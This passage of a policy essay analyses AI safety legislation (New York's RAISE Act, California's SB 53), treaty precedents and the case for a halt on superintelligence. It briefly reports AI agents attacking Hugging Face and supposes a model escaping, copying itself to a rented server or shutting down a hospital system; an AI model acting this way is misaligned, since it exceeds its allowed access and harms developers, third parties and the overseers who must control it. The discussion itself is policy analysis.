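| Release of a dangerous model | Illegal if it creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No such ban |
| Highest penalty for a first violation | $10 million | $1 million |
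| Highest penalty for each later violation | $30 million | $3 million |
| Companies with the most duties | More than $100 million spent on computing to train frontier models | More than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year |
| Smaller models that copy a frontier model's abilities | Covered if the copying cost at least $5 million | Covered only above 10^26 operations |
| Harm that counts as a catastrophe | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |

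The most important loss for a halt was the ban on releasing models that, as the National Law Review explains, could help someone make a weapon of mass destruction or commit serious crimes without meaningful human intervention. Suppose a company's tests in 2027 show that its new model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. The company publishes the results honestly, follows its own framework and releases the model. The attorney general could have argued under the June text that the release itself was illegal, but under the March text the company has probably not broken the law.

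Hochul's objection has some merit, because the bill didn't say how much risk is unreasonable, and a developer might have learned the answer only in court. But courts routinely decide whether a driver or a doctor took reasonable care. The amendment could have made the ban more precise, for example by letting the new office define unreasonable risks, but instead it removed the ban. Even the original ban would have fallen well short of a halt, because it applied to release and not to training, and the developer would have made the first decision about the risk.

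The change from a spending test to a revenue test exempts some well-funded start-ups from most of the duties, including the earlier example with $50 million in revenue. Training a model with 10^26 FLOP in 100 days takes 29,000 H100s, which would cost about $140 million at $2 an hour for each chip, a common rental price in 2025. The original spending test would therefore have covered nearly every company that trained a frontier model at that time, including that start-up.

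The definition of a reportable incident also became narrower. According to DWT, the original covered events that create a demonstrably increased risk of critical harm. That could have included a model's theft or escape before anyone was hurt. The Hugging Face breach would have been more likely to qualify under the original wording than under the four categories that replaced it.

Some of the amendments strengthened the law. They lowered the number of casualties that counts as a catastrophe and introduced the summaries of risk from internal use. They also created an office that can write further rules, a broader power than California's law gives its agency. New York lost a standard that courts could have applied to dangerous models, but its officials can now adjust the remaining duties without going back to the legislature. A later governor could appoint people who use that power very little.

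### Stronger laws since July 2026

Pressure for stricter rules grew after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. By October Illinois had joined California and New York in regulating frontier developers, and its law added independent audits, which the other two states' laws lack. Support also comes from the centre-right. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank AEI, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

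New York is also setting up enforcement. On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce state AI laws, investigate possible harms and help develop policy, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that the financial regulator's new AI office has opened registration for large developers ahead of the 1 January deadline. In California, the governor's office has proposed a power to shut down models in an emergency. Once a law has staffed offices and registered companies, it is somewhat harder to abandon, because some officials have a reason to defend it.

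OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, asked California on 21 August to extend the law to models in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor those models for serious incidents and strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. According to The Next Web, OpenAI also wants the law to cover conduct that could bypass another party's security controls "and compromise the third party's confidential information".

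This would cover the Hugging Face breach, but not much more. It would not cover a model that copied itself to a server its developer had rented, because the model would not have bypassed anyone else's security. A model that shut down a hospital's booking system without gaining access to patient records might not qualify either, because the proposal requires a threat to confidential information. The proposal also lets the developer decide whether to train a model.

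Some observers suspect that OpenAI wants to burden its competitors. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, whose company AI Squared specialises in AI control systems. He thinks monitoring costs could create a "moat" around established developers, but accepts that the protections may also be necessary. OpenAI says its own new safeguards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A year earlier, it told Governor Newsom that large firms can absorb compliance costs but early-stage teams often cannot.

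The moat argument depends on who would have to comply. If California kept the $500 million revenue test, the new duties would not apply to early-stage teams. Even without that test, a company that can pay for a training run above 10^26 operations is not small in the usual sense. The argument would be stronger if the state lowered the compute threshold but kept the same duties.

OpenAI's support may not last, since its position changed within a year. It favours what it calls "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible rules that later become a national standard. That standard could make the state laws permanent at the federal level or replace them with something weaker. Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, wants the national law to include a mechanism for pausing development, which would be more useful for a halt than anything OpenAI asked of California. Miles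 Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, has pointed out that less than a year earlier some of the companies now asking for regulation were trying to overturn most state AI laws.

OpenAI made its request in the last days of California's legislative session. The state passed two laws on auditing in September but does not appear to have adopted the changes to SB 53.

### What it takes to undo each legal form

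The table ranks five legal forms from the easiest to undo to the hardest:

| Form | Who can undo it | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary code | Each company, for itself | Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice |
| Executive order | The president, with a signature | The 2023 order lasted 448 days |
| Regulation | The agency, by issuing another rule | The diffusion rule stayed on the books for 18 months after officials stopped enforcing it |
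| Treaty | Any member for itself, usually after giving notice | The United States left a nuclear missile treaty in 2019 after six months' notice |
| Statute | The legislature, usually with the executive's signature | New York replaced the original RAISE Act after 98 days |

The EU's Code of Practice is stronger than its place in the table suggests, because a company that leaves it still has the duties in Article 55, whereas a company could drop a promise with no statute behind it at any time.

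Treaties rank below statutes for durability because a member can often leave a treaty on its own, even though changing the terms normally requires every member's agreement. In 2019 President Trump withdrew from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles without a vote in Congress. To repeal a federal statute, opponents usually need a majority in the House, 60 of 100 votes in the Senate and the president's signature. A halt would be most durable with both a treaty and a national statute. If a president left the treaty, the national ban would remain until Congress repealed it, and if one country wanted to relax its ban, the others would have a right under the treaty to object.

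The laws that governments weakened were all new. Colorado replaced its AI Act before it took effect, New York rewrote the RAISE Act within months of signing it, and the EU postponed high-risk duties that had not started. SB 53 has been in force for 11 months and the EU's systemic-risk duties for 16, and neither has lost anything important. This is a small sample over a short period, but it suggests a halt law should start soon after it passes, because companies that have already paid to comply have less to gain from repeal. That protection would be weaker for a halt, which would keep costing developers money every year.

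A government can also leave a law in place and stop enforcing it. The RAISE Act rules out private lawsuits, so if the attorney general's office stops enforcing it, nobody else can. The US Endangered Species Act lets ordinary citizens sue, and a law student was among those who sued a federal agency over the Tellico Dam. A halt law could include a similar right. But federal courts hear only plaintiffs who can show a concrete injury, and someone who fears a future superintelligence might not qualify. State courts are often less strict about this, so a right to sue might work better in a California law than in a federal one.

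## Whether partial laws bring a halt closer

Supporters of a halt have to decide how much effort to spend on laws that fall far short of one. The usual reason for supporting such laws is that they are stepping stones. The argument has three premises:

1. A government can reuse the offices, definitions and data of a transparency law when it starts to license or ban AI development.
2. Passing a weak rule makes a stronger one easier to pass.
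3. Governments can take the remaining steps before anyone builds superintelligence.

A law could help through either of the first two, but only if the third also holds. MIRI, which wrote one of the main halt plans, accepts without much enthusiasm that partial laws could help. Its *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* distinguishes bills that are easier to pass, "functioning more as stepping stones to more ambitious legislation", from proposals that would address the core problem. MIRI says it has much more to offer on the second kind.

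### Reusing offices, definitions and data

The United States built its licensing system for medicines in steps. A 1906 law mainly banned adulterated and mislabelled drugs. In 1937 a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, and the next year Congress required companies to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe before selling it. If the FDA did not object in time, the company could go ahead. Since 1962, after thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, companies have needed the FDA's explicit approval. The agency could use its existing inspectors and laboratories as it moved from checking labels to licensing drugs, but the change took 56 years and two disasters.

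A 2025 Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would begin in a similar way. Developers would have to give the Department of Energy essentially all information about their most advanced systems, including the weights, before deploying them. The bill would also require a recommendation to Congress within 360 days on permanent federal oversight, which could include licensing. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a post giving its author's personal view, calls the bill a great first step. The author expects it to build technical skill in government, make the United States more credible in international talks, and set a precedent for imposing costs on AI development. The post also notes that the bill requires no disclosure before training or internal use. Congress does not appear to have passed the bill.

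Chip records may be the easiest thing to reuse. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a study of ways to monitor AI chips, recommends that countries agree on standards for chip registries and customer checks now, because more ambitious controls will need the same institutions later. It also warns against laws that rely on technology nobody has developed yet, since regulators lose credibility when they can't enforce a rule.

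A halt law might also reuse definitions from existing laws. In *What are the theories of change behind SB53 and the RAISE act?*, an online discussion, one participant asks whether the two laws are symbolic, slightly useful in themselves, or groundwork. Someone replies that they are groundwork, because such bills establish large training runs as something to regulate and catastrophic risk as the reason. The benefit would come later, if auditors learn to tell whether a model is dangerous or deceptive. However, a halt law could not copy California's compute threshold, which is far above the MIRI draft's cap.

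The main objection to the first premise is that a transparency office has neither the staff nor the mandate to refuse anything. California sends incident reports to an emergency office that mostly prepares for wildfires, earthquakes and floods. To turn down a training run, an agency would need engineers to assess the training plan, lawyers to defend the refusal in court, and a statute stating the grounds for refusal. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, concludes that a robust US system for tracking and licensing frontier models would almost certainly need new legislation, though existing powers might achieve some of its goals. The Sanders-Casar bill would also create a new department rather than rely on an existing office, and the department would have Cabinet rank, according to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban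 AI 'superintelligence' as tech CEOs urge U.N*.

Officials would also lack the methods they need. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a US think tank, examined OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework and found that its most important requirements, including severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits, depend on methods that do not yet exist. The institute says the blueprint presents a sequence of steps as a list of obligations and leaves out the prerequisites.

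This objection is much stronger against a safety licence than against a compute cap, because compliance with a cap is far easier to check. A modest office with good records of companies and computing clusters could therefore support a cap fairly soon, but one that has only collected companies' published safety frameworks would be much less useful.

### From a weak rule to a stronger one

Recent events in the US states seem to support the second premise. California began with a transparency law (SB 53), Illinois added audits, and California's governor's office now recommends an emergency shutdown power. Some opponents of regulation expect this kind of progression. Albergotti (2025), in *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks*, wrote that AI companies opposed the modest SB 53 because they saw it as the first step down a slippery slope.

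It is hard to say how much the first law contributed to the later ones, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in between. The sequence also looks different if it starts in 2024 with SB 1047, which would have required shutdown capability. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that after that bill was vetoed, several state bills focused more on transparency and less on liability. New York then gave up its ban on dangerous releases and adopted much of the wording of California's weaker law.

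Weak rules can also satisfy the demand for regulation, and companies can cite commitments they have already made to avoid other requirements. In August 2025 OpenAI asked Governor Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's requirements if they had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* notes that the EU code is voluntary.

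False assurance is harder to measure. A legislator who knows that California has an incident-reporting law might assume that officials would receive a report when a model escaped and attacked a company. In the Hugging Face case, the state's office said the law did not require a report. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) similarly argues that a large company could lawfully state in its published safety framework that it does "essentially nothing" about the risks.

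The advocacy group's title refers to another danger, that Congress might adopt California's standard nationwide and stop states from going further. Albergotti reported that the White House saw SB 53 as another reason to seek a federal block on state laws. If that effort succeeded, SB 53 would have helped prevent further state laws.

Even without pre-emption, early choices can be hard to reverse. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025), a paper on complexity in AI governance, argues that early measures can set a system on a course that is hard to correct with later rules, and recommends designing policies from the start so that they can be revised or withdrawn. One version of SB 53 would have required audits only from 2030. The legislature dropped this clause, but if it had stayed, companies could have opposed any earlier date by arguing that California had already settled the matter.

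The best reply to these objections is that the alternative to a weak law is usually no law. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI argues that critics of SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act identified real flaws but drew the wrong conclusion, since the likely result of defeating such bills is "worse law or no law at all". The commentary is aimed at people who consider the bills badly designed or too strict, but its argument applies just as well to a campaigner who would reject SB 53 in the hope of getting a halt.

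Invented numbers can illustrate the trade-off between the first two premises. Suppose that without partial laws, Congress has a 10% chance of passing a halt in time, and a halt that passes has a 20% chance of working because officials have no registers or inspectors. The overall chance of success is then 2%. Now suppose partial laws reassure some voters and lower the chance of passage to 8%, but the records they create raise the chance that a halt works to 40%. The overall chance rises to 3.2%. If the laws instead produce little except published promises, and the chance that a halt works rises only to 22%, the overall chance falls from 2% to about 1.8%. Supporters of a halt should therefore accept more political risk for a chip register than for another transparency law.

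### The ozone treaties

The most encouraging precedent for the second premise is the protection of the ozone layer. In the Vienna Convention of March 1985, countries promised to cooperate on research and exchange information, but they set no limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that were damaging the layer. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which froze CFC consumption and then required a 50% cut by the end of the century. Within five years, they had replaced the cut with a phase-out. Countries have since eliminated about 99% of the controlled substances, and the ozone layer is recovering.

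The Vienna conference helped by asking the UN Environment Programme to continue negotiations on CFCs, with the aim of adopting a protocol in 1987 if possible. The convention's own duties mattered less, since it entered into force a year after countries had signed the protocol.

Other events helped. Two months after the Vienna conference, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In 1986 DuPont, the largest CFC producer, accepted the idea of international limits. It faced possible American rules that would not bind its foreign competitors, and it could hope to sell substitutes. Vienna may have sped up a binding agreement, but it probably wouldn't have produced one without the hole and DuPont's change of position.

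Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had established that CFCs caused the ozone hole. They acted on a serious but unproven danger, which may be the most relevant precedent for a halt. The protocol also restricts trade with countries that haven't joined, and it lets members tighten the limits on listed chemicals by a vote, without ratifying a new treaty. A compute cap would need a similar procedure so that members could lower it as algorithms improve.

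### The climate treaties

Governments tried the same approach with climate change and had much less success. The 1992 climate convention aims to stabilise greenhouse gases at a level that prevents dangerous interference with the climate. It requires countries to report their emissions but sets no binding limits. In 1997 the Kyoto Protocol added binding targets for rich countries, but it took more than seven years to enter into force. The US never ratified it, and Canada withdrew.

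The Paris Agreement of 2015 instead has each country set its own target, publish it and update it every five years. Countries must follow this procedure, but missing a target doesn't break the agreement. Expected warming this century has fallen since 2015, so the agreement has probably done some good. But the concentration of carbon dioxide has risen from about 356 parts per million in 1992 to more than 420. After three decades of detailed reporting, governments still haven't met the convention's aim, which is discouraging for anyone who expects better evidence about AI to lead to strict limits by itself.

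| Feature | Ozone | Climate | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would have to change | A small number of chemical producers, then their customers | Nearly every company and household | A few developers and chip suppliers |
| Who sets the limits | The treaty's members together | Each country, under the Paris Agreement | Each developer, under the state laws |
| What producers can sell instead | Replacement chemicals | Clean energy, which was expensive at first | Existing models and specialised AI |
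| Rivalry between major powers | Limited | Strong | Very strong |
| Planned next step | A protocol on CFCs by 1987 | Negotiations on targets from 1995 | Reviews and recommendations, but no talks on a halt |

A rule on AI would have to reach only a few companies, as with ozone, which makes enforcement easier, but the money and rivalry involved make agreement harder, as with climate. The state laws on safety frameworks closely resemble the Paris Agreement, though California can fine a company for breaking its own framework. DuPont could replace one refrigerant with another, but a company that hopes to automate most human work with superintelligence has no comparable substitute to sell.

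Scher and colleagues mention other treaties that members strengthened without amending. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has never had an amendment, but members have adapted it at conferences every five years. The Biological Weapons Convention relies on similar conferences, which have added voluntary confidence-building measures. This example is only partly reassuring, because the convention has been in force since 1975 and still has no inspection system.

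### The time left for further steps

The table shows how long five earlier rules took, and when a halt would apply if governments began work in January 2027 and moved at the same speed. The California figure includes the time spent on SB 1047, which failed.

| Rule | Starting point | Date it applied | Time taken | Equivalent date for a halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties on systemic-risk models, with fines | AI Act proposal, April 2021 | August 2026 | 5 years 3 months | April 2032 |
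| Montreal Protocol | Vienna Convention, March 1985 | January 1989 | 3 years 9 months | October 2030 |
| California's SB 53 | SB 1047 introduced, February 2024 | January 2026 | 1 year 11 months | December 2028 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Bill introduced, March 2025 | January 2027 | 1 year 10 months | November 2028 |
| EU nudification ban | Council's first text, March 2026 | December 2026 | About 9 months | October 2027 |

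These dates are probably optimistic, since only the nudification ban forbids anything outright, and it met little opposition. They also allow time for only one major law or treaty, while a gradual approach would need several in a row.

A halt would have to come before AI can take over AI research, because superintelligence could follow within months or a few years. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues cited independent experts whose median dates for automated AI research ranged from 2028 to 2033. Some forecasters now expect it much sooner. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, judged in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. If that forecast is right, a halt at the pace of SB 53 would come about a year too late. Even the Montreal pace might be fast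 enough if the later dates cited by Scher and colleagues are right.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, who study AI's effects on society, give a reason to doubt the shortest forecasts. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they argue that AI has progressed rapidly on tasks where software can check the answer but much less on open-ended work. When they asked frontier agents to do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the test regularly with better models. One set of rejected papers is limited evidence of what models will be able to do a year or two from now, particularly as the three researchers themselves expect capabilities to keep improving quickly.

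Legislatures can also move much faster in an emergency. Congress passed the Patriot Act within 45 days of the attacks of 11 September 2001. The act greatly expanded surveillance powers and drew partly on proposals that officials had already prepared. The export controls on Anthropic's models came only ten days after the executive order that disclaimed mandatory licensing. Scher and colleagues want a draft agreement ready for when world leaders decide to act. Partial laws might help then by supplying records and experienced staff, even if they had not yet led to stronger laws.

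Relying on an emergency is dangerous because the emergency may come too late or do too much damage. Andrea Miotti, who founded and runs ControlAI, argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) that governments should act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". He has also warned that better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips could make monitoring impossible within a few years. If he is right, the time for enforcement could run out even if superintelligence is still far away.

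### Disagreement over the right first step

MIRI and ControlAI both want to proceed in stages but would start differently. MIRI would begin with chip tracking, confidential information-sharing between AI companies and officials, and hotlines between the United States and China. ControlAI would begin with a ban. Its *UK ASI Draft Bill* would forbid developing superintelligence in Britain, restrict its precursors and start negotiations on an international agreement. In September, Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that bills in both Britain and the United States sought a ban.

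Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, says that testing models before release and controlling their export "fall far short" of dealing with the danger. He argues that these measures treat AI as a powerful weapon in human hands, while the leading companies are trying to build autonomous systems that no one controls. ControlAI is just as critical of some stricter measures. Its *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* rejects a US ban on new data centres because the ban would restrict only one of the things developers need, and companies could build them in other countries.

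There is also a dispute about what campaigners should ask politicians for. *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*, an essay by the originator of ControlAI's lobbying plan, accuses other organisations of avoiding the subject of extinction because they thought politicians would not listen. He reports that ControlAI briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in just over a year and that 112 supported its campaign. A critic replied that only 35 of the 112 were among the 650 members of the House of Commons, and that a motion about chatbots had attracted 33. The critic thinks better evaluations and more money for Britain's AI Security Institute might achieve as much. The signatures show that many politicians will listen to the argument about extinction, but they are weak evidence that those politicians would vote for a costly ban.

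The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2025 statement calling for a prohibition, is more welcoming of partial laws. In *Michael Kleinman reacts to breakthrough AI safety legislation*, it called new state protections "a landmark moment" but said more work remains.

Ziosi and colleagues value SB 53 for the evidence it produces, whether or not it ever leads to a halt. They write that the law "will not, and should not, be the final chapter" of US policy, but they leave the next step open until there is better evidence, and they do not propose a halt. They and MIRI could support some of the same laws for years before having to settle their disagreement.

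Kapoor and his colleagues would put much more effort into resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm from AI, and into reforming institutions. They think human and organisational change, more than progress in capabilities, will determine how fast AI transforms society. They think some of the industry's strongest critics make the same mistake as its chief executives by assuming that superintelligence would overcome every human and organisational obstacle. They accept that slowing change "can buy valuable time", but they expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They therefore want defences that work even if governments cannot keep such models from spreading.

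Narayanan and Kapoor opposed drastic restrictions more directly in an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), arguing that limiting powerful AI to a few organisations would concentrate power and make society more fragile. A halt that applied to everyone would avoid part of this problem, but it would give governments considerable power over computing. Making society more resilient would also help during a halt, because existing models would stay in use. But if superintelligence could disempower humanity, as halt supporters fear, better institutions might not be enough for people to survive it.

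Other critics consider even the existing rules too heavy. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) summarises and disputes their argument that the United States should postpone regulation until it has secured its lead in AI. The argument depends on three assumptions: that the lead would last, that regulation slows developers significantly, and that arriving first adds more to security than it takes away. The second is doubtful for the current state laws, which mainly require developers to publish documents and report incidents. A halt would certainly slow them, so people who reject the argument against SB 53 might still accept it against a ban.

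Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Miotti, objects that "you can’t ban something that doesn’t exist". The ban on human cloning shows that this is wrong as a legal claim, but the objection has some practical force because superintelligence is hard to define in advance.

The AI researcher Gary Marcus is between the two camps. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he says the United States certainly needs an AI agency and may need a temporary pause, perhaps for several years, but he opposes a permanent ban by one country alone. An agency could therefore attract support from people who would vote against the rest of the Sanders-Casar bill. Whether it brought a halt closer would depend largely on whether Congress let it block training runs or only collect reports.
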